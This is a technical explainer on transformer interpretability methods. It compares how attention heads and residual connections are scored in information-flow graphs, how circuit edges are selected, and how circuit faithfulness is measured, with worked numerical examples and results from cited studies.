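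Several heads may also do one job together. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) ablated heads one at a time in models that answer questions about images. The results suggested that the transfer of information from image to text is spread across many heads rather than handled by a single specialised one. The researchers therefore switched to ablating many heads at once, 75% of them by default, to reduce the influence of interactions between heads. When they ablated more than half of the heads at a time, they needed fewer heads to reach the same faithfulness than when they ablated smaller fractions. If language models also spread work across heads in this way, a rule that uses only the largest head will underrate the edge, and so will IFR's filter.

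El, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Mechanistic Interpretability of Graph Transformers via Attention Graphs*, justify averaging the heads by arguing that they don't compete. They trained small transformers on networks such as scientific papers linked by citations, and compared the attention weights of the two heads in one-layer models. The correlation was sometimes weak but never negative, so they concluded that averaging keeps the important signals.

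That conclusion doesn't carry over to what the heads write into the stream. In the running example, both heads attend more to token 1 than to token 2, but their vectors from token 1 have opposite first entries. A model with two heads in one layer is also a limited guide to a model with twelve heads in each of twelve layers.

### What a merged edge hides

Two heads can serve different functions on the same edge. Ferrando and Voita looked for two kinds of head in Llama 2 7B. Previous-token heads take more than half of their input from the preceding token in at least 70% of cases. Subword-merging heads carry information from the earlier pieces of a word to the later ones, but don't meet the definition of a previous-token head. When a word has two pieces, both kinds of head can use the edge from the first piece to the second. A merged score would show a strong edge there, but not whether the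 model was passing on information from the previous token in general or combining the pieces of a word.

Ferrando and Voita could make this distinction only because they had recorded a score for each head. These scores also showed that the heads most important for addition problems were among the least important for general web text. An edge score that combined all 32 heads could stay about the same even if the heads contributing most to it changed.

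Manvi and Tajreen keep heads separate because "induction needs it". Induction is continuing a repeated pattern, such as completing "The cat sat. The cat" with "sat". One head first records at each token which token came before it, and a head in a later layer uses that record to find what followed "cat" last time. Both steps depend on particular heads, and a few known ones (4.11, 5.5 and 5.8) appeared in almost all of Manvi and Tajreen's graphs for GPT-2 small.

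They then turned off the selected edges, about 71 per prompt, and renormalised the remaining attention. The logit of the correct token fell by 4.42 on average, compared with 0.09 when they turned off random sets of the same size. They acknowledge that part of this gap arises because the selected edges carry far more attention than the random ones. They also didn't build a graph with merged heads, so we can't tell from this result whether keeping heads separate helped.

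One head may be enough for some tasks. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) describes a method that uses a single attention head from a circuit to trace an answer back to its source passage, and this method did better than several others. Other heads in that circuit also attended to the answer but spread more of their attention over the surrounding text, so averaging them with the more focused head would make the result less precise.

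An edge can score low even when its heads make large contributions, because those contributions can cancel. If two heads carried (3, 0) and (−3, 0), ALTI's order would give the edge no score because the vectors sum to zero, although removing either head would change the stream. IFR's order might show the first head, but it would set the second to zero. Scoring the heads separately therefore isn't enough if the score sets opposing contributions to zero. Capturing both heads also requires a signed score or a length.

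Heads 10.0 and 10.7 in GPT-2 small, which push the logit of "Mary" in opposite directions, probably cancel in part on the edge they share. But proximity doesn't measure effects on the logit. Each head's contribution to the edge's score depends on the rest of the residual stream, and head 10.7 could score high if its vector pointed in a similar direction to the sum.

Oskin found a large gap between net and gross counts. In his main model, about a dozen earlier components accounted for 90% of the input to a typical feed-forward unit when he let positive and negative contributions cancel, but it took many thousands when he counted absolute values. His components were much smaller than heads, so the gap may be much smaller for the heads on a single edge.

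### Tests of the head rule

No published study appears to have changed only the rule for combining heads and then tested whether the resulting circuits were faithful, though such a comparison may exist in an appendix somewhere. The closest evidence concerns input tokens. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, compared a plain average of attention weights with a weighted sum in which every head has its own learned coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$:

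$$\mathrm{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s).$$

The score for a part $s$ of the input is a weighted sum of $A_{\ell h}(s)$ over the heads, where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to $s$, averaged over the tokens of the generated text. The plain average is the special case in which all coefficients are equal. The coefficients were chosen so that the scores best predicted how the probability of the model's original answer changed when random halves of the input were hidden. This took 2,000 training examples with 32 ablations each, or about 64,000 runs of the model, but the same coefficients then worked on new examples.

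They tested the scores by removing the five highest-scoring parts of the input and by checking how well the scores predicted the effect of random removals. The learned coefficients consistently beat the average on three models with roughly four to eight billion parameters. The average did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. In one example, that model had to find a player's shortest field goal in a match report. One head attended to the three relevant distances, but two others attended to seemingly unrelated text, and averaging the heads gave the highest score to an apparently arbitrary token.

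This is good evidence that treating all heads alike can hide useful information. It is weaker evidence about edges within a layer, because the coefficients also changed the balance between layers, which may explain some of the improvement. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also combined attention weights, so their results don't show whether it is better to add vectors before or after scoring them.

Two other comparisons varied only the head rule, but they did not measure faithfulness. *Calibrating Transformer Attention via Task-Space Sensitivity Feedback* (2025) compares two ways of combining the heads' attention maps in a text classifier: taking a plain average, or giving more weight to heads with concentrated attention. The second rule raised accuracy by 2.3 to 4.7 percentage points on five datasets. It therefore makes a better classifier, but it may not describe more accurately how an existing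 model works.

*Training-Free Spectral Fingerprints of Voice Processing in Transformers* (2025) compares three ways of weighting heads when measuring how attention patterns respond to changes in a sentence. Equal weights and weights based on each head's total attention gave effects with the same signs and peak layers. This agreement is almost guaranteed because a head's attention weights sum to one at every receiving position, so every head has the same total unless the researchers drop some tokens first. Learned weights gave smoother curves across layers but led to the same conclusions about the early layers, which is slightly more informative.

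A direct test would take fairly little compute, because one run of the model produces all the per-head vectors. Researchers could combine these vectors under each rule, keep the same number of edges each time and ablate the rest. Fixing the number of edges matters because a threshold of 0.04 is much stricter when applied to single heads than to their sum.

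## Counting the residual connection

An attention block adds its heads' vectors to a residual stream that already has content. In the running example, the stream at position 2 was (4, 0) before the block and (5, 3) after it, so most of the first entry was already there. A score that covers only the heads shows where the block's output came from but not where the new state of the stream came from, so it makes the tokens look far more mixed than they are.

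### How much the tokens mix

Attention weights sum to one over the source positions, so a position's existing content appears in them only as the weight the position gives to itself. In the running example, the residual connection supplies (4, 0) to position 2, while the heads together carry only (0, 2) from token 1. The average attention weights, 0.70 on token 1 and 0.30 on token 2, misleadingly suggest that position 2 now holds mostly information from token 1.

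In their 2021 paper, Kobayashi and colleagues measured how large this error is in real models. They compared the length of everything the heads carry from other positions with the length of everything that comes from the position itself:

$$r_i = \frac{\big\| \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_h a^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j) \big\|}{\big\| \sum_{j \ne i} \sum_h a^h_{i,j} f^h(x_j) \big\| + \big\| \sum_h a^h_{i,i} f^h(x_i) + x_i \big\|} .$$

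They call $r_i$ the context-mixing ratio. In the running example, the vector from token 1 has length 2 and the self edge's vector, (5, 1), has length 5.10, so the ratio is 0.28. Without the final $x_i$, the self edge's vector would be only (1, 1), and the ratio would rise to 0.59.

The gap was wider in BERT-base on Wikipedia text. Measured by attention weights, an average of 97% of a token's new state came from other tokens. Using the lengths of the heads' vectors instead gave 85%. This fell to 22% when the residual connection was added and to 19% when layer normalisation was also included. The figures for RoBERTa-base were similar, with a final value of 16%.

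Part of the reason is that the heads' combined transformation shortens vectors. Kobayashi and colleagues estimated that it reduces a typical vector to 0.88 of its length in BERT-base. Heads also give much of their attention to tokens with short transformed vectors, and the learned gains in layer normalisation then slightly increase the residual's share. The ratio ranges from 15% in BERT-large to 37% in BERT-tiny, whose heads lengthen vectors.

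These percentages describe one block at a time. By the tenth layer, the "old content" at a position includes whatever earlier attention blocks added there, so there can be a lot of mixing overall even if the ratio is low in each layer. BERT and RoBERTa normalise the stream itself after each addition, whereas GPT-2 normalises only the copy that each block reads, so its figures may be quite different.

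### A fixed half or a measured share

Abnar and Zuidema correct for the residual connection without measuring it. Let $V_l$ hold the vectors at all positions in layer $l$, and let $W$ be the matrix of attention weights averaged over the heads. If the heads simply copied the source vectors, the next layer's vectors would be

$$V_{l+1} = V_l + W V_l = (W + I)\, V_l .$$

Each row of $W$ sums to one, and so does each row of the identity matrix $I$. Dividing by two makes the rows of their sum add up to one again, which gives rollout's corrected matrix:

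$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I .$$

The edge from token 1 therefore has a score of 0.35, half of 0.70. The self edge has a score of 0.65, which is 0.15 (half of 0.30) plus the fixed 0.5 for the residual connection. The residual connection's share is half because the attention weights sum to one, regardless of the vectors' lengths.

Kobayashi and colleagues object that nothing justifies this equal split, and Ferrando and colleagues list it among rollout's drawbacks. For BERT-base, the split implies an average mixing ratio of 49%, more than twice the 22% that Kobayashi and colleagues measured before including layer normalisation. The correction remains convenient because it needs only the attention weights. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) suggests the same equal split for graphs of encoder models such as BERT, which read the whole text at once.

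Abnar and Zuidema's results allow a narrow check of the residual correction. They trained a six-layer model to choose between singular and plural verbs, replaced each input token in turn with a placeholder, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They then correlated these changes with the attention from a special token that the classifier reads. In the first layer, rollout differs from raw attention only by the residual correction, and the correlation was 0.32 with the correction and 0.69 without it. Halving the weights leaves the other tokens in the same order, so the correlation must have dropped because the special token moved up the ranking. In the last layer, rollout did much better than raw attention (0.71 against 0.29), but it had also multiplied scores across layers by then, so this doesn't show that the residual connection should get half the weight.

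Ferrando and Voita measure the residual's share instead. IFR scores the old stream as one more vector in the sum and adds that score to the self edge only. In the running example, the self edge scores 0.67, of which the residual supplies 0.44, and the edge from token 1 scores 0.33. If we left the residual out of the normalisation, we would divide by the heads' total proximity of 5, and that edge would score 3/5, or 0.60.

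Rollout's 0.35 is close to IFR's 0.33 only because of the numbers in the example. The table repeats the calculation with a residual ten times as long and the heads unchanged.

| Treatment | From token 1, residual (4, 0) | Self edge, residual (4, 0) | From token 1, residual (40, 0) | Self edge, residual (40, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention weight, no residual | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
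| Rollout | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| IFR with the residual left out of the normalisation | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| IFR | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Lengths of the summed vectors, residual included | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

At a single node, both IFR rows give the same order for the edges from earlier positions, because those edges share a denominator. The choice between the rows matters when a researcher applies one threshold to the whole graph. Without the residual, the heads' scores add up to one at every node, even where the heads barely change the stream, so the graph keeps many edges that contribute very little.

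### What a self edge can mean

IFR's self edge combines two things in one number, the new content a head writes at this position after reading the token there and the old content that passes through. The 0.67 in the running example includes both.

Other vectors would give the same score. If the residual were (5, 1) and the heads carried nothing from token 2, the sum would still be (5, 3), and the self edge would score 6/9, all of it from the residual. If the residual were instead (1, 0), and head 1 carried (4, 0) and head 2 carried (0, 1) from token 2, the self edge would again score 6/9, but the heads would account for five of the six units.

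At the first position in a text, the heads can attend only to that position, so the self edge scores one in every layer whatever the heads compute. This fixes the scores of twelve of the 168 self edges in the graph of the Mary and John sentence.

Merging the two events is optional, and IFR does it only for attention. In the feed-forward step, Ferrando and Voita draw two edges between the same pair of nodes, one for the block's output and one for the residual connection. *VISIT* (2023), which turns one run of a model into a graph, gives the residual connection its own edge. Doing the same for attention in IFR would add 168 edges to the Mary and John graph but require no new calculation, because IFR already scores the residual separately. Separating the two is harder in ALTI, because Ferrando and colleagues add the residual to the heads' vectors before scoring.

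Even a separate edge for the residual connection would not isolate what a token contributes about itself, because the connection also carries information that earlier heads added from other tokens. This may include the name that an earlier head fetched, as in a late layer at the last position of the Mary and John sentence.

### When the residual is very long

IFR's shares sum to one at each node, so a longer residual leaves a smaller share for the heads even if they carry the same vectors. With a residual of (40, 0), the stream's new state is (41, 3) and the residual's proximity is 40. The heads' proximities don't change, so the share of the edge from token 1 falls from 3/9 to 3/45, or 0.07. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the edge at 3/9 and delete it at 3/45.

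A good argument for the lower score is that later blocks read a normalised copy of the stream, so a long residual weakens everything else in it. Llama 2, for example, divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 4.1 for (5, 3) and 29.1 for (41, 3). After that division, the (0, 2) from token 1 is about seven times smaller with the long residual, so a later head with the same weights would receive about a seventh of the signal. This roughly matches the fivefold fall in IFR's score.

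Kobayashi and colleagues offer some indirect support. Several groups had found that they could remove many of a model's heads, or replace the attention patterns with uniform ones, and lose almost no performance. If attention contributes only a small share of the residual stream, that would help explain these results.

But a share covers all the entries of the stream, and a later head may read only one direction. Suppose the first entry raises the logits of "Mary" and "John" equally, while the second raises "Mary" and lowers "John". The logit difference then depends only on the second entry, and token 1 supplies two of that entry's three units whether the residual is (4, 0) or (40, 0). Dividing the stream by a positive number can make the difference smaller but can't reverse its sign. Training could also compensate for the division by increasing the later weights.

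A contribution can also affect the output indirectly, as with the S-inhibition heads, which change the name movers' queries. To capture such effects, *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) scores edges using the direction in the residual stream that the later head reads.

*When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied a different architecture, Attention Residuals, in which each block combines the outputs of earlier blocks using learned weights that sum to one. Researchers can therefore read each source's share directly from the model. In both attention and feed-forward blocks, the source with the largest average share was not the one with the largest causal effect. The result doesn't test IFR, whose shares are proximities rather than learned weights, but it shows that a source's share of a sum can be a poor guide to its effect.

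I find the second argument stronger when the aim is to identify a circuit. Only attention moves information between words, so the model can't solve the Mary and John task without it, even if it contributes little to the residual stream. A low score at a node with a long residual therefore doesn't justify dropping an edge without an ablation.

Dilution may also affect comparisons between layers. In models like GPT-2 and Llama 2, no step rescales the stream itself, so it can grow as blocks add to it. A late head would then need a longer vector than an early head to get the same share. Ferrando and Voita found that individual heads in Llama 2 7B passed a threshold of 0.01 less often in the upper layers, and they suggest that the model performs more specialised operations there. A longer residual could produce the same pattern, and the frequencies alone aren't enough to tell which explanation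 is right.

### The first full stop

Ferrando and Voita found an extreme case in Llama 2 7B. They took 1,000 sentences from a collection of web text and recorded how much every head and feed-forward block contributed to each token's residual stream. They mapped the results so that tokens with similar patterns lay close together. One cluster stood apart, and 823 of its 826 tokens were the first full stop in a text.

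At these full stops, the heads and feed-forward blocks contributed almost nothing except in the first few and last few layers, so the residual passed through most layers nearly unchanged. The same happened when the full stop didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

Later tokens did use this position. In one head in layer 18, they divided their attention between the start-of-text token and the first full stop. Ferrando and Voita conclude that, up to the last three layers, the stream at the full stop takes over the role of the start-of-text token, and it seems to act as a second attention sink. They mention Cancedda (2024), who traces the behaviour to what an early feed-forward block writes into one part of the stream.

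The shares don't show why the residual dominated. The heads may have carried very short vectors to the full stop, or they may have added vectors of ordinary length to a residual vector that was already extremely long. Measuring the vectors' lengths would distinguish these cases. The pattern was visible because Ferrando and Voita recorded the heads' scores without the residual for this analysis. If they had merged the residual into the self edge, that edge would have scored close to one, the same score it would get if the position's heads attended only to that position.

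### Graphs with no residual edge

A component graph replaces the residual connection with direct links between components, so the connection has no score of its own. Each link carries the content that one component added to the connection.

In the running example, suppose the old (4, 0) was the sum of the token's starting vector, (1, 0), and an earlier feed-forward block's output, (3, 0). A component that reads the stream at position 2 after the attention block then has four incoming edges: two from these earlier sources, one from head 1, which wrote (3, 1) in total, and one from head 2, which wrote (−2, 2). In that order, their proximities to (5, 3) are 1, 3, 4 and 0. Head 1 gets half of the total, and the old content gets the other half, split over two edges. Token 1 no longer has its own edge, because each head's output combines what it read from both tokens.

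The old content's share now also depends on how that content was built up. If the starting vector were (9, 0) and the feed-forward block had written (−5, 0), the stream would be the same at every point from the attention block onwards. But the starting vector would overshoot the sum and have a proximity of only 1, while the feed-forward block's would be 0. The old content's share would fall from 0.5 to 0.2, and head 1's would rise to 0.8. In a token-position graph, IFR would give the same scores in both cases, because it uses only the total of (4, 0).

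This makes it harder to compare circuits by their number of edges. In GPT-2 small, a component graph can link a head in the first layer to the output with one edge. In Ferrando and Voita's graph, the same content must take 23 steps at the same position to reach the end of the last layer, eleven through attention blocks and twelve past feed-forward blocks. Keeping 5% of the edges therefore means something different in each graph.

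The two kinds of edge also differ in what ablation removes. In the running example, zeroing the self edge removes (5, 1) from the stream, including everything earlier layers wrote at that position, so no later block receives it. Cutting the edge from head 1 to one later component removes (3, 1) only from that component's input.

*MIB* had to adapt IFR to its component graph before comparing it with other methods. In the adapted version, an edge scores highly when the earlier component's output is similar to the later component's input. This version omits the residual term and the self edge, so the benchmark tests IFR's similarity score more directly than it tests the token-position graphs that Ferrando and Voita built.

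## Choosing which edges to keep

After scoring every edge, researchers have to decide which ones form the circuit. Ferrando and Voita choose them with a search that starts at the prediction and works backwards.

### The search from the top down

The search begins with a single node, the residual stream at the final position after the last layer. It then repeats three steps:

1. Look at every edge that enters a current node.
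2. Add the edge to the graph if its score is above the threshold τ.
3. Make the sources of the added edges the new current nodes.

The search ends at the tokens' starting vectors, or earlier if no edge passes.

In the Mary and John sentence, the top step stays at the last position, because a feed-forward block can't bring in information from other positions. The attention block below it has edges from all fourteen positions. If the edge from "Mary" passes the threshold, the search continues at "Mary" in the layer below, and at any other position whose edge passes. In the running example, the edge from token 1 scores 0.33 and the self edge scores 0.67, so a τ of 0.3 keeps both. A τ of 0.4 keeps only the self edge, and token 1 drops out of the graph unless another layer has a stronger edge from it.

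Because the scores entering a node sum to one, at most 24 edges per node can pass a τ of 0.04. With fourteen tokens, at least one always passes (leaving aside the filter on single heads), since the largest of fourteen shares can't be below 0.07. With a hundred tokens and evenly spread scores, none would pass, so the same τ is stricter on long texts. Feed-forward blocks tend to score higher than heads because IFR doesn't divide their output into parts. Ferrando and Voita suggest that one could use a separate threshold for feed-forward blocks, but didn't try it.

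The search is fast because one run of the model supplies all the vectors. It took 5 seconds for 50 Mary and John sentences, compared with 8 minutes for the method of Conmy and colleagues, which tests edges by replacing what they carry.

### Local scores

IFR's scores are local. They sum to one at every node, whether that node supplies most of the prediction or almost none of it. To compare edges at different nodes, we can give the final node a flow of 1 and pass it down in proportion to the scores:

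$$F(u) = \sum_{v} F(v)\, e_{v,u} .$$

Here $e_{v,u}$ is the score of the edge from source node $u$ to receiving node $v$, and that edge carries $F(v)\,e_{v,u}$.

Suppose the only route from the final node down to some node runs through edges of 0.8, 0.25 and 0.25. That node carries 0.05 of the flow, so an edge of 0.3 into it passes on 0.015. An edge of 0.1 into another node that carries 0.9 of the flow passes on 0.09, six times as much. A threshold τ of 0.2 keeps the 0.3 edge and drops the 0.1 edge. Lowering τ to 0.09 keeps the 0.1 edge, but it also keeps every other edge of at least 0.09, including those into nodes that carry almost no flow.

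One response is to stop dividing by a total at each node. In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) ran IFR's backward search but scored each head's vector by its L1 length, because proximity correlated poorly with how well the kept graph reproduced the model's output probabilities. L1 length has the same units at every node, but it doesn't measure how much of the vector reaches the prediction.

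Kervadec and colleagues needed large graphs. In OLMo2-7B, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the graph grew, with no sharp drop at a small size. A threshold of 0.001 on the length kept 30% of the edges on average, which was enough to recover at least the most likely next token. The researchers set all dropped edges to zero, including dropped residual connections, so some of the error may come from the zeros themselves.

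### Scoring whole paths

The flow $F$ multiplies the scores along each path and adds up the products, as attention rollout does with attention weights. Multiplying the layers' matrices computes this sum over every path at once. Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats each weight as the capacity of an edge and finds the most that could travel between a token and the output. A path can then carry only as much as its lowest-capacity edge, and paths that share an edge share its capacity.

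Jin, Dong and Li (2026), in *RIFT*, treat each edge as a resistor instead. An edge of weight $c_e$ has resistance $1/c_e$, the resistances along a path add up, and a token's score depends only on its best path:

$$\mathrm{RIFT}(s) = \Big( \min_{P} \sum_{e \in P} \frac{1}{c_e} \Big)^{-1} .$$

$P$ ranges over all paths from token $s$ to the final position. A single weak edge is enough to give a path high resistance, since a weight of 0.01 adds 100 and a weight of 0.5 adds only 2. The method finds the best path with little computation by working down from the last layer and recording the smallest resistance from each node to the output. Each layer needs only the results of the layer above.

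We can compare the rules on two stacked layers, each with the running example's IFR scores. In each layer, position 2 takes 1/3 from position 1 and 2/3 from itself, and position 1 takes everything from itself. Token 1 has two routes to position 2, because it can cross in either layer. The products of the scores along these routes are 2/9 and 3/9, which add up to 5/9. Token 2 has only one route, with a product of 4/9.

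| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Products summed over paths (rollout) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Maximum flow | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Best path by resistance (RIFT) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Narrowest edge on the best path (widest path) | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Rollout ranks token 1 higher only because it has a second route, and extra layers add more routes. Information can move from position 1 to position 2 but not back, so with twelve such layers token 1's share, summed over all routes, is 0.99, even though position 2 draws no more than a third from position 1 in any single layer.

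Jin and colleagues make this argument in general. In a model with $L$ layers, a token $m$ positions before the answer has

$$\binom{m+L-1}{L-1}$$

routes to it. With 28 layers, that is 28 routes from the previous token and about 3 × 10²⁷ from a token 100 positions back. If every edge had the same weight $c$, rollout would give a token $c^L$ times its number of routes, maximum flow would give it $c(m+1)$, and RIFT would give every token $c/L$. Real attention weights are far from equal, so this is a baseline and not a description of a model. Still, very many weak paths can add up to a large score that reflects only how early a token comes. Abnar and Zuidema had expected this bias in models that read from left to right, and recommended normalising for the number of positions each token can attend to.

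Some methods, such as *SCAN* (2026), which edits facts in language models, prune by summed paths. *SCAN* adds the products over paths of every length and keeps the highest-ranked nodes up to a cumulative threshold. Ranking by flow corrects for unimportant nodes, but it can introduce the position effect. In the twelve-layer example, the bottom layer's edge from token 1 to position 2 carries 0.004 of the flow, while token 1's self edge carries 0.99. A flow threshold of 0.01 would drop the edge to position 2, even though its local score is 0.33.

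### Testing the path rules on tokens

Summing over paths did well in Abnar and Zuidema's own placeholder test. By the third layer, maximum flow reached a correlation of 0.70 with the measured effects, while rollout was at 0.51. By the sixth layer, the two were about equal. But the model in that test read the whole sentence at once, so early tokens had no extra paths.

Jin and colleagues tested four left-to-right models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, three from the Qwen3 family and one from Llama 3.2. All the path rules used the same edge weights (attention averaged over heads, with half the weight given to the residual connection), so the comparison isolates the effect of how paths are combined. In the synthetic prompts, the model had to look up a letter in a list of records such as "river: M", follow a chain of two records, or recall the first of two conflicting values. Other prompts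 were questions with one-word answers about Wikipedia paragraphs.

In each prompt, they replaced each of twelve tokens with a random token of the same kind and measured how much the model's support for the answer changed. They did this twice per token, then computed the rank correlation between the average change and each score.

Across nine datasets with 576 held-out prompts, RIFT's average correlation ranged from 0.52 to 0.68. Jin and colleagues roughly estimate that the highest attainable correlation with the averaged changes was 0.86 to 0.91. Single replacements were noisier. The effects of two random replacements of the same token correlated at only 0.59 to 0.71, and RIFT predicted the effect of one replacement 77% to 96% as well as the other replacement did. RIFT beat rollout, maximum flow and plain distance from the answer in every dataset, by 0.23 to 0.88, and none of those three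 exceeded 0.37. Jin and colleagues had decided on these comparisons before measuring any effects on the held-out prompts. In 383 of the 384 Qwen3 prompts, maximum flow ranked the tokens from earliest to latest.

This is strong evidence against summing over paths in such models, at least without a correction for position, which they didn't test. The case for resistance in particular is weaker, since the widest path, which uses only the narrowest edge, tied with RIFT in four of the nine datasets. On the synthetic tasks, a score that only marked which tokens belonged to the relevant records would have reached a correlation of 0.65 to 0.70. Among the other tokens, RIFT's correlation was just 0.19 to 0.33, so much of its success came from finding the right record. Jin and colleagues hypothesize that content travels along a few strong routes.

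Finding a circuit also takes much more than ranking tokens. In 94% to 100% of prompts, the best route for the token that held the answer moved between positions only once. A graph built from such routes would contain little more than a direct edge. Path scores also take the attention weights as given, so they can't show how the second "John" shifts attention towards "Mary".

### One ranking for the whole graph

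Methods for component graphs usually avoid the path problem by scoring each edge with a direct estimate of its effect on the output. These scores are on the same scale across the model, so researchers can rank all the edges together. The simplest rule, top-k, keeps the *k* edges with the largest absolute scores.

Top-k can keep edges that have no path to the output. For example, the edge from the input to some head might score 0.9, while the head's effect spreads over twenty outgoing edges that score about 0.05 each. Top-k takes the 0.9 edge early but may take none of the twenty, and then the head can't affect the output.

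Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, instead build the circuit greedily from the output. At each step, they add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a component already in the circuit, along with that edge's source. On GPT-2 small, this gave more faithful circuits than top-k. Every component has a route to the output, but some may have no route from the input. Hanna and colleagues remove those afterwards, so the circuit can end up with fewer than *k* edges. In the example above, the greedy method can't add the 0.9 edge until it has added one of the weak edges. IFR's search has a similar limitation because it doesn't continue upstream through an edge that fails the threshold.

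*MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) goes through the strongest edges in order and adds each one together with the highest-scoring complete path through it. Adding the 0.9 edge would then also add a weak outgoing edge. In a small graph neural network with 18,240 edges, trained to compute shortest paths, this recovered a circuit of ten parameters that theory had predicted. In a transformer's component graph, however, paths differ greatly in length, and the rule would probably favour long ones because it adds up absolute scores along each path.

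Each layer can also have its own threshold. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) describes a rule based on each layer's cumulative score, which avoids comparing layers whose scores have different scales. A clean-up step then removes everything that has no path to the prediction.

Conmy and colleagues' method removes edges one at a time instead of sorting them, and makes a removal permanent if the output changes by less than a threshold. On the greater-than task, this left 68 of about 32,000 edges. The result depends on the order of removal. Methods that learn a mask over all edges at once avoid this, but they have their own settings to tune, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out.

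Researchers must also decide what to do with negative scores. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores, because edges that hurt performance are still part of what the model does. Head 10.7, for example, lowers the logit of "Mary". Keeping only edges with positive scores would produce a circuit that performs the task better but describes the model less accurately.

### How much better selection helps

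The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task, a competition built on the *MIB* benchmark, gives a fairly direct test of the selection step. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, started from one set of gradient-based scores (EAP-IG, a refinement of edge attribution patching) and tried three changes to the greedy method:

- They resampled the training data ten times and dropped edges whose scores did not keep a consistent sign. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, 9.1% of edges had both positive and negative scores across ten samples.
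- They reserved a fixed fraction of the circuit for the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute value.
- They replaced the greedy search with integer linear programming, which finds the set of at most *k* edges with the highest total score, subject to every component in it having an edge in and an edge out.

The table shows their chosen combinations on the public test sets. The distance measures how far the behaviour of circuits of various sizes is from the full model's, so lower is better. The performance measure shows how well circuits do the task, so higher is better. Both "new" columns use integer programming, combined with the reserved fraction for distance and with resampling for performance.

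| Task and model | Distance, greedy | Distance, new | Performance, greedy | Performance, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 small | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Mary and John, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Mary and John, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
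| Easy science questions, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

Each measure improved in four of six cases, mostly by a few per cent. The multiple-choice test set has only 50 prompts, so differences that small may not mean much there.

Integer programming alone did no better than this. On the validation data, it reduced the distance in three of six cases and raised performance in two. Resampling alone raised performance in all six, but increased the distance for Qwen-2.5 on the Mary and John task from 0.025 to 0.285.

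Nikankin and colleagues found that integer programming reached much higher total scores than the greedy search, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. They attribute this to the scores, which only approximate each edge's importance. Adding the scores up may also be part of the problem. When two edges carry the same information, removing either one alone has little effect, so even exact scores for the two edges would add up to less than the pair contributes.

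*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three selection changes together matched or slightly beat the plain EAP-IG baseline on distance in six of nine cases on the competition's private test data. The distance was 0.01 higher in two of the other cases, but it rose from 0.14 to 0.45 on multiple choice with Llama-3.1.

Improving the scores sometimes helped more than changing how edges were selected. In another *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025) averaged the scores of four methods, one of them a learned mask. For GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, this raised performance from 1.85 to 2.43, while the selection changes reached 1.89. Also in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) scored complete paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the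 same task, their method's distance was 0.02 for GPT-2 small but 0.57 for Qwen-2.5, where random scores gave 0.72.

The best rule for selecting edges may depend on how they are scored. For each scoring method, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) therefore uses validation data to choose between top-k and greedy selection, and between signed and absolute scores. This makes comparisons between scoring methods fairer, because a single fixed rule could favour one of them.

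## Testing whether the circuit reproduces the model

The performance and distance figures in the previous section come from faithfulness tests, in which researchers ablate every edge outside the circuit and measure the remaining logit difference.

Hanna and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the greedy search, write the input to each component $v$ in such a run as

$$\sum_{u} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big).$$

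The sum runs over the earlier components $u$ that feed $v$. The switch $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, $z_u$ is what $u$ outputs during this run, and $z'_u$ is what it outputs on the counterfactual input. Including every edge gives an ordinary run on the original prompt, while including none gives the same result as a run on the counterfactual input. When the circuit includes only some edges, components receive mixtures of the two, which changes their own outputs.

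### The faithfulness score

*MIB* turns the measurement into a ratio:

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

Here $m$ is the logit difference, $C$ the circuit, $N$ the full model and $\varnothing$ the model with everything ablated. Suppose the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 3 for the circuit and −1 for the fully ablated model. The score is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

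Wang and colleagues divided the circuit's difference by the full model's without subtracting a baseline, which would give 3/4, or 0.75. The baseline matters more when the counterfactual input has the opposite answer. In one of Hanna and colleagues' tasks, GPT-2 small completes "Tirana, the capital of" with "Albania", and the counterfactual input names another capital. The model's average difference is 6.12 on the original prompts and −6.72 on the counterfactual ones. A circuit that gave both countries equal scores, and so did not favor the right answer, would have a faithfulness of 0.52 by the formula above and 0 by Wang and colleagues' ratio.

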